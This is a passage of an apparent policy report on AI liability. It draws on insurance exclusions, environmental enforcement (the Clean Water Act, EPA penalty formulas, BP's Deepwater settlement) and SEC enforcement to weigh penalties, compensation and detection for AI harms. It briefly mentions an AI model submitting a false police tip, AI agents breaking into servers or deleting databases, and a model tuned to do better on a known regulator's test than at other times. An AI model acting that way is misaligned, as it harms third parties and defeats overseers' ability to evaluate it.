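Insurers are mostly moving away from covering AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, and The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to claims from any use of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most American commercial insurers use, published forms for excluding generative AI from general liability policies, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. LaPorte (2026), in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, reports that by July state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions, including requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Insurers with approval may still choose to cover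 AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that most corporate policies are still assumed to cover AI, but that exclusions are likely at the next renewals.

Specialist policies fill part of the gap. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* describes a Munich Re product that guarantees a model's performance, an Armilla policy that requires regular checks of model quality, and a Testudo policy for companies that use generative AI. Limits on standalone policies run from $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. These limits suit a company whose chatbot gives bad advice, but even the largest is less than 1/700 of the $37.5 billion in the example.

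Insurers can handle large losses if the losses are independent. AI Central quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. They can't price a fault in a widely used model that leads thousands of companies to claim at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies the usual tests of insurability, including whether losses happen at random, whether the largest possible loss has a limit and whether the insurer can estimate it. A catastrophe from a frontier model does badly on the last two.

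OpenAI could not buy as much insurance as its potential lawsuits might require, according to a 2025 Financial Times report cited by EconoFact. EconoFact also says that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Anthropic warns in its filing to go public that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can pay, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company also discloses in the filing that insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is far smaller than the harms discussed in this section.

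*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that private insurers and the industry cover the first layers of losses from a catastrophe and the government covers the rest, as in the American scheme for nuclear accidents. In return, the government could demand security measures, transparency or premiums. Premiums would matter most for deterrence. If the government covered losses above $10 billion for free, the developer in Ramakrishnan's example would stop at the $50 million programme, because it would pay nothing for the risk of larger losses.

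## What does environmental enforcement show?

The schemes for charging AI developers in advance are still proposals, but American pollution law has kept penalties and compensation apart for more than fifty years. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, a factory needs a permit to discharge waste into a river, and the permit limits how much of each pollutant it may release. A factory that exceeds a limit can owe a civil penalty to the US Treasury, whether or not anyone downstream lost money. People who did lose money must sue separately. After an oil spill, government trustees can also claim natural resource damages, which pay for restoring the water, the coast and the wildlife.

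### Suing for money that goes to the Treasury

Private citizens can enforce the Clean Water Act too. Anyone whose interests a violation harms or may harm can sue the polluter in federal court after giving 60 days' notice, unless a government is already "diligently prosecuting" its own case. Plaintiffs who win receive no damages, but the court can order the polluter to stop the pollution and pay their legal costs.

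In Polinsky and Che's model, nobody sues when the award is zero. People still bring citizen suits without an award because the polluter may have to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers and because environmental groups want the court order itself.

The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Friends of the Earth, Inc. v. Laidlaw Environmental Services (TOC), Inc.* (2000). Laidlaw ran a hazardous waste incinerator in South Carolina that repeatedly released more mercury into the North Tyger River than its permit allowed. When Friends of the Earth gave notice in April 1992 that it planned to sue, Laidlaw asked the state to sue first, drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. Laidlaw and the state settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period.

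Friends of the Earth sued anyway, and the trial court let the case proceed. The court found that Laidlaw had gained $1,092,581 by breaking its mercury limit but set the penalty at $405,800, about 37% of the gain. The judge thought this penalty would deter Laidlaw because the company also had to pay its own lawyers and would have to reimburse much of the plaintiffs' legal bill. Before legal costs, Laidlaw was still about $687,000 better off than if it had obeyed the law.

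Laidlaw argued that the plaintiffs had no right to seek a penalty because the money would go to the government. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It reasoned that a penalty discourages further violations, which helps people who use the river, such as a Sierra Club member who wanted to canoe nearer the plant. The Court relied on Congress's view that penalties deter, and quoted an older opinion's statement that judgments about deterrence "can lay little claim to scientific basis".

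However, private plaintiffs cannot seek penalties for violations that were wholly in the past when they sued, although the government can. Many AI incidents end within minutes. Under a law modelled on the Clean Water Act, a campaign group could probably not have sought a penalty for the false tip in Philadelphia, because the model submitted it once and stopped. The group would have had a better chance if the law had treated the missing safeguard as the violation, because a developer that let its agents submit forms without restriction would be in breach every day until it changed the setting.

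### How the EPA sets a penalty

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculates its penalties from two components, according to a training course by NEWMOA (2022), an association of waste regulators in the north-eastern states. The gravity component reflects how serious the violation was, including the harm it did or could have done to the environment and to the regulatory programme. The economic benefit component is what the company gained by not complying.

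Under EPA's *A Framework for Statute-Specific Approaches to Penalty Assessments* (1984), officials calculate a "preliminary deterrence amount", adjust it to the circumstances of the case and may adjust it again during negotiations. EPA's *RCRA Civil Penalty Policy* (2003), which covers hazardous waste, gives the formula as

penalty = gravity + multi-day component ± adjustments + economic benefit

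The multi-day component grows with the length of the violation. The adjustments can raise or lower the gravity and multi-day components but not the economic benefit. That fits the policy in EPA's *Calculation of the Economic Benefit of Noncompliance* (2005) that a penalty should at least recover what the violator gained. EPA also cites fairness, since a company that delays its spending on compliance would otherwise have an advantage over competitors that complied on time.

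Suppose a factory installs a $1 million treatment system three years late and saves $50,000 a year in running costs. If it can earn 8% a year on its money, the delay is worth about $260,000 and the running costs another $150,000, so the economic benefit is $410,000. If the gravity and multi-day components come to $100,000, the penalty is $510,000. The formula does not divide by the probability of having to pay, so the penalty deters the delay only if that probability is above about 80%. If it is 25%, the penalty has to exceed $1.64 million.

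The EPA can calculate how much a polluter gained by not installing a treatment system, because suppliers sell these systems at known prices. The gain from releasing an AI model a month early is harder to calculate because it has no comparable market price.

### Who received BP's money

On April 20, 2010, an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 workers. More than three million barrels of oil spilled into the sea over nearly three months. A federal judge approved BP's $20.8 billion settlement with the federal government and the Gulf states in April 2016. The figures come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Consent Decree with BP for the Deepwater Horizon/Macondo Well Oil Spill*.

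| Payment | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act civil penalty | $5.5 billion | 80% to a Gulf restoration fund, 20% to the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund |
| Natural resource damages | $8.1 billion | Trustees, for restoration projects |
| Natural damage discovered later | Up to $700 million | Trustees, for restoration projects |
| Cost of assessing natural damage | $350 million | Federal and state governments |
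| Response costs, lost royalties and a false-claims investigation | $250 million | Federal government |
| Economic losses of states and local governments | Up to $5.9 billion | Five states and several hundred local bodies |

BP settled separately with private victims. It estimated that it would pay $7.8 billion on more than 100,000 claims for lost income and property, according to Insurance Journal (2012), and another settlement covered people the spill had made ill. BP also agreed to pay $4 billion in its criminal case.

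Because these payments were separate, victims did not have to wait for the government to finish its case. PropertyCasualty360's *Oil Spill Administrator Says $5B in Claims Paid* (2011) reports that a claims fund that opened in August 2010 had paid more than $5 billion on 359,441 claims a year later. The government's lawsuit went through trials on BP's fault, the volume of oil spilled and the size of the penalty before the parties settled.

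Clean Water Act penalties for the spill would normally have gone to the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays for responses to spills. In 2012, Congress directed 80% of them to a trust fund for the Gulf instead, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *RESTORE Act*. BP's penalty was $5.5 billion, so $4.4 billion of it goes to the Gulf fund. States, counties and parishes get 35% of the fund for their own projects. A council of federal agencies and states directs another 30%, the states spend 30% under plans that the council approves, and 5% pays for research.

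Sending the penalty back to the region probably made it harder for the parties to bargain the penalty away. BP could not deduct the penalty from its taxable income, whereas companies can generally deduct what they pay to repair damage. Gulf states had little reason to want a penalty that went to the federal government. Without the change, both sides would have gained by labeling more of the money as damages and less as a penalty, which is a version of the settlement problem in Polinsky and Che's model. The change removed most of the states' reason to agree to this.

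Natural resource damages cover losses that belong to no particular person. The trustees planned restoration work and allocated money to it, including about $4.2 billion for wetlands and other coastal habitats, $404 million for birds and $163 million for sea turtles. They did not need to find out what every American would have paid to keep the Gulf's wetlands healthy. The same approach could work for a few AI harms. If made-up tips overwhelmed police websites, a developer could pay for a system that checks whether a tip came from a person. The approach would work badly for a general loss of trust in photographs, because nobody knows what would restore that trust.

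BP could also afford to pay. The settlement spread the payments over 16 years, and BP's parent companies guaranteed them, so payment did not depend on the assets of the subsidiary that owned the well. Regulators could ask for the same guarantee from an AI company that trains its models in a subsidiary, but it would not help if the whole group lacks the assets to pay.

### Do fines reduce pollution?

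Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, reviewed the evidence, most of it American. They found that inspections and sanctions reduce emissions, as well as later violations at both the targeted company and other companies.

The best-known study of how a fine affects other companies is Shimshack and Ward's *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), which followed 217 large pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996 using their mandatory monthly discharge reports. In an average month, just over 2% of the mills broke their discharge limits. One additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. In a state with 20 mills, that would cut violations from roughly five a year to fewer than two.

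Mills that were not fined improved almost as much as the one that was, probably because managers don't know how strict their regulator is and revise their guess when it fines a neighbouring mill. Warnings and formal orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection did much less than an extra fine.

The study relies on the mills' own reports, so the effect would look too large if fines led managers to hide violations. Shimshack and Ward compared the compliance rates that mills reported with and without an inspector present in the year after a fine, and found no significant difference. Employees who falsify reports also risk prison. A harder problem is that regulators choose when to fine. If they do so after an unusually bad spell, violations would probably have fallen somewhat even without the fine.

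In *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, a review for the EPA, Shimshack (2007) treats the deterrence of other companies as well established. He describes the evidence that this deterrence fades with time and has limited reach as suggestive but not conclusive. If it does fade, a regulator would have to keep fining companies to keep its reputation.

Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, studied 508 large chemical plants from 1995 to 2001 and separated the likelihood of a federal sanction from its size. Where enforcement was already strong, raising either one reduced pollution, but raising the likelihood worked better. Where enforcement was weak, raising either one was associated with more pollution. Earnhart and Friesen suggest that managers comply partly out of a sense of duty, and that a small threat weakens this sense of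 duty without frightening them into complying. These results give a reason to doubt Becker's cheapest policy, which was to fine very few offenders very heavily.

That last finding is less secure than the first, because regulators may threaten the plants that are already getting worse, and the study left out state penalties. Still, it weakens the case for large damage multipliers. In theory, the multiplier of 40 in the earlier example of server intrusions fully offsets the low chance of detection. If companies respond more to the likelihood of a penalty than to its size, the multiplier deters less than the theory predicts, and a regulator should spend more on tracing intrusions.

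*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) examines how penalties should change with a company's record. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA puts repeat offenders on a list of high-priority violators, who face higher fines. Using a simulation based on a model of how plants decide whether to buy cleaner equipment, the paper estimates that treating every violation alike would raise pollution damage by 164%, even with the same total in fines. A plant with a first violation can avoid the heavy fines by fixing the problem, so much of the deterrence comes from fines that are never paid.

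New York's RAISE Act similarly sets a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations. Escalating penalties suit small, frequent failures but do little about a developer whose first serious incident is a catastrophe.

The strongest research design comes from India. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with Gujarat's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants. The extra inspections were also assigned at random, and compliance improved only slightly. The regulator's own choices had been better because officials had some idea which plants were the worst and visited those far more often. The economists estimate that an inspection targeted by officials reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. For AI, this favours letting inspectors follow up suspicious incidents over limiting them to a fixed list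 of audits.

Inspections should also be hard to predict. Many American air monitors ran only one day in six, on a public schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days and found about 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local officials helped to lower pollution while it was being measured. A developer that knows when a regulator will test its model, and with what questions, could similarly make the model perform better on the test than it does at other times.

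*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost market value after environmental violations, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties. This suggests that shareholders expected few losses beyond the penalties themselves. Polluters mostly harm people who are not their customers, so buyers have little reason to leave. Similarly, a company whose server an AI agent has broken into cannot withdraw its business from the developer if it was never a customer.

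### What the EPA collected in 2025

EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026) has the most recent totals. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the agency concluded 2,127 civil cases, the most in nine years, and assessed $652 million in penalties. Of that, $449 million came from one case, against the truck maker Hino Motors for falsified emissions data. The remaining $203 million averages less than $200,000 per case across more than 1,100 cases with penalties.

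Companies also agreed to spend $6.4 billion on repairs and equipment to comply with the law, nearly ten times what they owed in penalties. Measured in dollars, the EPA therefore mainly makes polluters buy the safeguards they lacked. A regulator could likewise order an AI developer to install monitoring, whatever the size of the fine.

Totals like these depend on which administration is in office. Cases that ended in court fell to 49, from 104 in 2016. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), a campaign group, found that from inauguration day to the end of September, administrative penalties were 26% lower in real terms than in the same period under President Obama and 16% lower than under President Biden. Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden* reports that the group also counted 76% fewer civil lawsuits than in Biden's first year. Cynthia Giles,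 a former EPA enforcement chief, credited the previous administration with 93% of the year's penalties and civil compliance spending.

Large cases take years, so a drop in new lawsuits shows up late in enforcement totals, though companies may notice it much sooner. If a regulator's reputation fades as the research suggests, polluters will take more risks before the published figures fall. Citizen suits offer some protection against this, which is a reason to let people outside government enforce AI rules as well.

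### What carries over to AI

The Clean Water Act requires large plants to measure their own discharges and report them every month, and inspectors check the records. AI regulators have no comparable measurement. A developer covered by California's SB 53 can avoid its reporting duty by not looking for problems, which a mill cannot do.

Lawmakers could copy this part of the system by requiring a developer to examine a random sample of its agents' transcripts each month and report how many show unauthorised access, with criminal penalties for false reports. If a developer found three cases in a sample of 100,000 out of 200 million transcripts, the estimate for the month would be about 6,000, although with so few cases the true figure could easily be 2,000 or 15,000. Inspectors could review part of the sample themselves.

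The count would still be much less reliable than a mill's. A kilogram of suspended solids is the same in every river, but an unauthorised action by an AI agent can be anything from a shortened link to a stolen database. A monthly total would also miss all harm from models that people run on their own computers, and harms that leave no sign in a transcript, such as a user's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot.

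One fine might strongly affect the whole industry, since there are few frontier developers and they watch each other closely. But the mills in Shimshack and Ward's study released the same two kinds of pollutant under similar permits, so each mill could learn from another's fine what to expect. A developer would learn much less about the penalty for a privacy leak from a rival's fine for an agent's intrusion.

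Shimshack and Ward also treat the mills' violations as choices about production and maintenance, because truly accidental violations are unusual. Many AI incidents, by contrast, surprise the developer. It can be fined for careless testing, but it cannot control such incidents as directly as a mill controls its discharges. The evidence from pollution is therefore most useful for duties that a developer can plainly meet or neglect, such as keeping records, running a required test or restricting an agent's internet access.

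Evidence from environmental enforcement is least useful for catastrophes. The studies measure small, frequent violations at hundreds of plants, and blowouts like the one at BP's well are too rare for anyone to estimate how well penalties prevent them.

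## What does securities enforcement show?

Pollution law sends penalties to the state and mostly leaves victims to sue for themselves. American securities law, which governs shares and bonds, once did much the same. Since 2002, however, the government has been able to pass penalties on to the investors a defendant cheated, and since 2010 it has offered informants a share of the money their tips bring in. Economists have also estimated how much securities fraud goes undetected.

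### Two cases over one lie

Suppose a listed company hides its losses, so its shares trade at $30 instead of $25, and investors buy 10 million shares at the inflated price. When the truth comes out, the price falls to $25 and those buyers lose $50 million.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the financial markets, can sue for a civil penalty and for disgorgement, an order to give up the profit made from the violation. The buyers can sue for their $50 million in a class action. Either case can proceed without the other, and often only one happens. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, 2008) examined 585 federal enforcement actions over false accounts and found that only 39% had an associated class action.

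The SEC (2026) reports that it filed 348 enforcement actions and obtained orders for $1.095 billion in the fiscal year ending September 2026. It also returned about $731 million to more than 250,000 investors, an average of at most about $2,900 each. *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, compares the last three years.

| Fiscal year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
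|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement actions | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Civil penalties | $2.1 billion | $1.3 billion | $343 million |
| Disgorgement and interest | $6.1 billion | $1.4 billion | $752 million |
| Returned to investors | $345 million | $262 million | $731 million |
| Whistleblower awards | $255 million | $60 million | $158 million |

The 2025 figures for penalties and disgorgement exclude one case from 2009, which accounted for $14.9 billion of a headline total of nearly $18 billion, according to the law firm Sidley. They also exclude sums the SEC treated as already satisfied in other proceedings. On the same basis, the total ordered fell from $2.7 billion in 2025 to $860 million in 2026.

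WilmerHale reports that the SEC's leaders do not judge their success by case counts or dollar totals, but companies may judge it that way. If companies learn how strict a regulator is by watching how it treats others, as the paper mills seem to have done, a 40% fall in cases over two years will probably weaken deterrence.

### Fair Funds

Before 2002 the SEC could return disgorged profits to investors, but penalties went to the Treasury. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act now lets the SEC put penalties into a Fair Fund, a pool of money for the investors whom the violation harmed.

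In Polinsky and Che's terms, a Fair Fund partly recouples the payment and the award. It attracts no extra suits because the SEC decides whether to bring the case. The defendant pays the same amount wherever the money goes. The cost comes from finding the investors afterwards and working out what each of them lost.

Velikonja, in *Public Compensation for Private Harm*, studied all 243 Fair Funds created between 2002 and 2013, which were to distribute about $14.5 billion. Velikonja found that the funds, which critics had dismissed as a weaker version of class actions, often compensated investors for whom a private lawsuit was unavailable or impractical, such as customers cheated by their broker or fund manager. Velikonja acknowledges that some funds undercompensated investors.

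A few cases account for much of the money in the SEC's Fair Funds. ISS Governance's *SEC Fair Fund Settlements Add to Investor Recoveries* puts the ten largest funds at a combined $5.1 billion and lists among recent funds $500 million from Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened fake accounts. Between 2004 and 2010, the SEC became less willing to create funds from penalties on companies. *SEC Monetary Penalties Speak Very Loudly, but What Do They Say?* counts more than twenty funds from corporate violators in 2004 and only one in 2010.

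Some losses are too small to repay. Compass Lexecon (2026), an economic consultancy, gives the examples of brokers who handle millions of small orders slightly badly and traders who move prices by fractions of a cent. If 2 million customers each lose three cents, the total is $60,000, and sending out the money would cost far more. The $20 that the AI shopping assistant cost each user would be easier to repay, because the developer could credit its users' accounts.

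### Disgorgement when nobody lost money

Courts measure disgorgement by the defendant's gain, and for years the SEC often sent the money to the Treasury, sometimes after collecting more than the defendant had made. The Supreme Court limited both practices in *Liu v. SEC* (2020). According to the American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Restitution Third*, the defendants had raised nearly $27 million from foreign investors through an immigration programme, and the SEC accused them of spending the money in breach of the offering's terms. The Court held that disgorgement was lawful if it did not exceed the wrongdoer's net profits and went to victims.

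Lower courts then disagreed about who counted as a victim. The federal appeals court in New York required proof that investors had lost money, while those in Boston and San Francisco did not. On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* that the SEC need not prove a loss. Ongkaruck Sripetch had taken part in schemes involving at least 20 penny-stock companies. In some of them, he and his partners acquired shares, promoted them, and sold them after the price rose. The SEC sought more than $4.1 million from him.

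Justice Gorsuch's opinion relies on old property cases. In one, a Kentucky man ran tours of a cave, about a third of which lay under his neighbour's land. The neighbour had no way into the cave and lost nothing, but the court still ordered the man to hand over a third of his profits.

The same reasoning could help with AI harms that nobody can price. If the law protected chatbot users' conversations the way it protects land, a developer that sold them without permission would have to give up the profit, and a court could pay the users without deciding what their privacy was worth. But disgorgement alone would not deter the developer. If it had a one-in-three chance of being caught, it could expect to keep two-thirds of the profit.

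*Sripetch* leaves open whether the SEC may seek disgorgement when it cannot feasibly pay investors. The SEC also argues that a law Congress passed after *Liu* lets it keep the money for the government. If it wins, disgorgement will again need not reach any victim. Cadigan, Shah and Skey (2026), in *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*, expect another dispute over whether defendants can insist on a jury when the SEC seeks disgorgement, as they already can when it seeks penalties.

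### How much fraud escapes detection?

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to measure how much corporate fraud is detected. Andersen audited Enron and about a fifth of large American public companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, all of Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had a strong incentive to look for problems they could blame on Andersen. Journalists, investors and short sellers (who profit when a share price falls) also examined these companies more closely.

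Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. If the two groups were equally dishonest, and if the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients, then

chance of detection = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught

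For example, if 3% of the other companies and 9% of the former Andersen clients were caught committing fraud, ordinary scrutiny would detect one fraud in three.

The answer depended on the definition of fraud. It was 29% for frauds that auditors brought to light, 34% for companies that had to correct their accounts for more than clerical errors, 47% for frauds that led to class actions and 52% for those in the SEC's accounting enforcement releases. Dyck and colleagues prefer an estimate of 33%, with a margin of error from 24% to 45%, which combines the first two measures because new auditors were most likely to catch those problems. They conclude that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. (They use "fraud" loosely, since companies usually settle these cases before a court decides whether anyone meant to deceive.)

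Both assumptions are open to challenge. On eight measures of fraud from 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients were no more likely to cheat than other companies, although its reputation suggests they were worse than most. The gap between former Andersen clients and other companies also mostly disappeared in 2004–2006. The second assumption is certainly too generous, since some frauds must have stayed hidden even then. The true chance of detection is therefore probably below a third, so the estimate is useful as an upper limit. The sample is small, with only 21 frauds in the auditor-detected group.

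Under the 1/*p* rule, a one-in-three chance of detection implies a damage multiplier of three. But a company that is caught does not always pay. Karpoff and colleagues found that companies paid fines or civil settlements in only 231 of their 585 cases, or 39%. Multiplying one-third by 39% gives a 13% chance of paying, which implies a multiplier of nearly eight. This estimate is rough because the studies cover different companies and years, but it shows that a multiplier based on detection alone can be far too low.

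American law lets the SEC seek a penalty set at a multiple of the profit only for insider trading. A court can order an insider trader to give up the profit and pay a penalty of up to three times that amount, so a one-in-four chance of paying is enough to remove the expected gain. For other serious violations, the maximum penalty for each one is a fixed amount or the defendant's gross gain, whichever is larger. A defendant who gives up the profit and pays a penalty equal to it breaks even if the chance of being caught is one in two, and comes out ahead if it is one in three.

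### The market's own penalty

Companies caught lying to investors lose far more in market value than they pay in legal penalties. Karpoff and colleagues studied the 585 companies that the government charged with this between 1978 and 2002, following them until late 2005. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, but the companies lost an average of 38% of their market value as the news came out. At that rate, a company worth $1 billion would lose $380 million.

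Karpoff and colleagues divide this loss into three parts. In the example, about $93 million of the fall corrects the inflated share price, about $33 million reflects expected fines and lawsuits, and $253 million is lost reputation, meaning that customers, lenders and suppliers will offer the company worse terms. The reputational loss is more than seven and a half times the expected legal penalties.

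They also found that for every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08, of which only 36 cents came from legal penalties. With a one-in-three chance of detection, shareholders' expected loss per dollar of inflation is 12 cents from legal penalties alone and about $1.03 from the whole $3.08. The larger figure is enough to make the deception unprofitable on average for anyone who keeps their shares, but not for an executive who sells before the truth comes out.

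The reputation figure is the least certain of the three because it is what remains after subtracting the other two. Varma, in *Reputational Cost of Cooking the Books*, criticised the method in an early version of the study, which estimated the reputational penalty at twelve times the legal one. A scandal can also lead investors to conclude that the business was always weaker than the corrected accounts suggest, and subtraction would count this as lost reputation. Even if the true reputational loss were half the estimate, it would still be nearly four times the legal penalty.

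### Paying the informant

A regulator that cannot raise penalties enough can try to raise the chance of detection. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines all reported fraud cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators detected much of the fraud that people expect auditors, investors and the SEC to find. People were more likely to expose fraud if they had access to information or stood to receive money. Concern for reputation mattered little except to journalists.

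In 2010 Congress required the SEC to pay informants between 10% and 30% of what it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The SEC paid more than $158 million to 65 people in 2026, an average of about $2.4 million. The money comes from a fund that the SEC fills with sanctions, so it does not reduce what victims receive. The defendant's payment, the victim's award and the informant's reward for a single violation can therefore be three separate sums.

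The accounting researchers Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested whether these rewards deter accounting fraud. Some states already paid people who exposed fraud against the state, which could include fraud on a state pension fund that owned a company's shares. Companies with such shareholders already had reason to fear informants in 2010, while for others the threat was new. Berger and Lee found that fraud became less likely at the companies newly facing this threat, relative to the rest. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but this comparison is more informative than a count of tips or cases, which can rise even while companies cheat less because rewards also bring more fraud to light.

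### Shareholders paying shareholders

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, set out the best-known objection to investor class actions in 2006. When a company settles with people who bought its shares at an inflated price, the money comes from the company, and so from its current shareholders. Many large investors belong to both groups. Suppose an investment fund owns 2% of a company and 2% of the claims against it. The company settles for $50 million, of which the lawyers take $12.5 million. The fund loses $1 million through its shareholding and receives $750,000 from the settlement. Over many such cases, a diversified investor mostly pays itself and loses the lawyers' share. Insurance does not change this much, because companies pay the premiums.

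Coffee's argument against settlements as compensation is strong for large, diversified investors. It is weaker for a retired couple who bought one company's shares at the top and sold them after the crash, since they lost money that other people gained. The payments may also still deter misconduct, because shareholders who lose money can press directors to replace the managers. But a penalty paid to the Treasury instead of investors would have the same effect on the managers, without the cost of finding out who bought shares and when.

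That suggests leaving the job to public enforcement, as Bratton and Wachter proposed. Cox (2011) replied that this would mean giving the SEC a larger budget and making it responsible for private losses. The latest totals are a good reason for caution, since public enforcement can shrink by 40% in two years while investors' right to sue stays the same.

The objection does not apply to Fair Funds when the defendant is a broker who cheated customers, because the customers do not own the broker, but it applies fully when the defendant is a company that misled its own shareholders. In 2006 the SEC recognised the problem and made the effect on injured shareholders one of its two main considerations in fining a company.

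### Charging people instead of companies

When a company commits fraud, the person who decided to do it often bears little of the penalty. Suppose an executive will receive a $5 million bonus for faking the company's results. If the SEC fines the company $50 million and the executive owns 0.5% of the shares, the fine costs the executive $250,000. With a one-in-three chance of detection, the expected cost is about $83,000.

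If the SEC instead makes the executive give up the bonus and pay a penalty of the same size, the expected cost rises to about $3.3 million, which is forty times as much but still less than the $5 million bonus. The penalty would have to reach $10 million to remove the gain, and many executives could not pay that. Other sanctions do not depend on the offender's wealth. The SEC can seek to ban people from working in the securities markets, as it did in many of the 113 follow-up cases it filed in 2026, and prosecutors can seek prison.

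The SEC has moved in this direction. Ram reports on the legal blog The D&O Diary that the SEC's enforcement leaders said in 2026 that they had revived the 2006 statement on penalties and no longer wanted large payments from companies while the people responsible went unpunished. Two-thirds of the SEC's standalone cases in 2026 charged at least one individual.

Charging individuals works best when someone deliberately broke the law for personal gain, but many AI incidents don't fit that description. The Anthropic employee who wrote the test instructions that led to the false tip in Philadelphia presumably gained nothing and did not expect the model to submit a form. Threatening such people with fines would mainly give them a reason not to report mistakes. Personal penalties would make more sense for an executive who skips a required test to release a model a month early, which is much closer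 to the case of the executive with the $5 million bonus.

### Applying this to AI developers

Coffee's objection mostly does not apply to AI harms, because people whose servers are hacked or whose medical records are leaked are seldom shareholders in the developer. Compensating them moves money from people who profited from the risk to people who did not. The objection does apply if a listed developer misleads its own investors about safety, which will matter more once Anthropic and others sell shares to the public.

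Rewards for informants could transfer fairly easily to frontier AI, since many employees of frontier developers can read transcripts. But a reward set as a percentage of the penalty is large only if the penalty is large, and the $1 million maximum under SB 53 would not cross the threshold of the SEC's programme. A state could set the reward separately, for example by promising at least $2 million for evidence of a concealed incident, whatever the developer pays. It would have to guard against employees who cause an incident in order to report it, much as a state that tops up victims' awards has to guard against staged accidents.

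The Andersen method could also work here, and a regulator could use random inspections instead of waiting for an event like an accounting firm's collapse. Suppose a developer has 2,000 business customers whose AI agents act on other companies' systems. Inspectors choose 200 at random, search all their transcripts for unauthorised access, and find it at 12, or 6%. Among the other 1,800, ordinary monitoring and complaints reveal it at 36, or 2%. The detection rate is then about one in three. Random selection removes the need to assume that the two groups were alike, although the search must still find nearly everything. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be from about 17% to 64%, so the multiplier could be from under two to nearly six. A larger sample would narrow the range, but this method too would miss harm that leaves no trace in the transcripts.

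Share prices are much less likely to help measure victims' losses from AI harms than from securities fraud. In a securities fraud, the victims' loss is largely the fall in the share price, so a court can start from the market's figure. When an AI agent breaks into a server or a chatbot leaks a conversation, the developer's share price reflects only what its shareholders expect to lose. If they expect that victims will never trace the harm, the price may not move at all.

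Lost reputation could still punish a developer. Investors, lenders and suppliers can refuse to deal with a company that lied to them, and a business can switch developers if its AI agent deletes its database. People who are harmed but were never customers, like the neighbours of a polluting factory, do not have that option.

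## How are victims paid when the penalty goes to the state?

A penalty paid to the Treasury doesn't compensate the people who were harmed. They can sue as a group, or claim from a fund financed by penalties or by taxes on an industry. New Zealand pays people injured in accidents regardless of who was at fault.

### A class action that reached almost everyone

An ordinary coupled lawsuit against Anthropic produced what the plaintiffs' lawyers call the largest known copyright recovery. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued in 2024. Judge William Alsup ruled that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, and another judge gave final approval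 on July 20, 2026.

By April 2026, authors and publishers had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 books on the settlement's list, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The lawyers first asked for $300 million in fees and received $101.6 million. Fees, expenses and the cost of distributing the money take about 8% of the fund, which leaves a little over $3,000 for each claimed book.

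The first payments from Anthropic's copyright settlement went out in the week of November 23, more than two years after the authors sued. They came to $2,203.56 per book, about 70% of the total, and authors of traditionally published books keep half by default (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*). The rest will be paid after Anthropic's last payment into the fund, although Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals.

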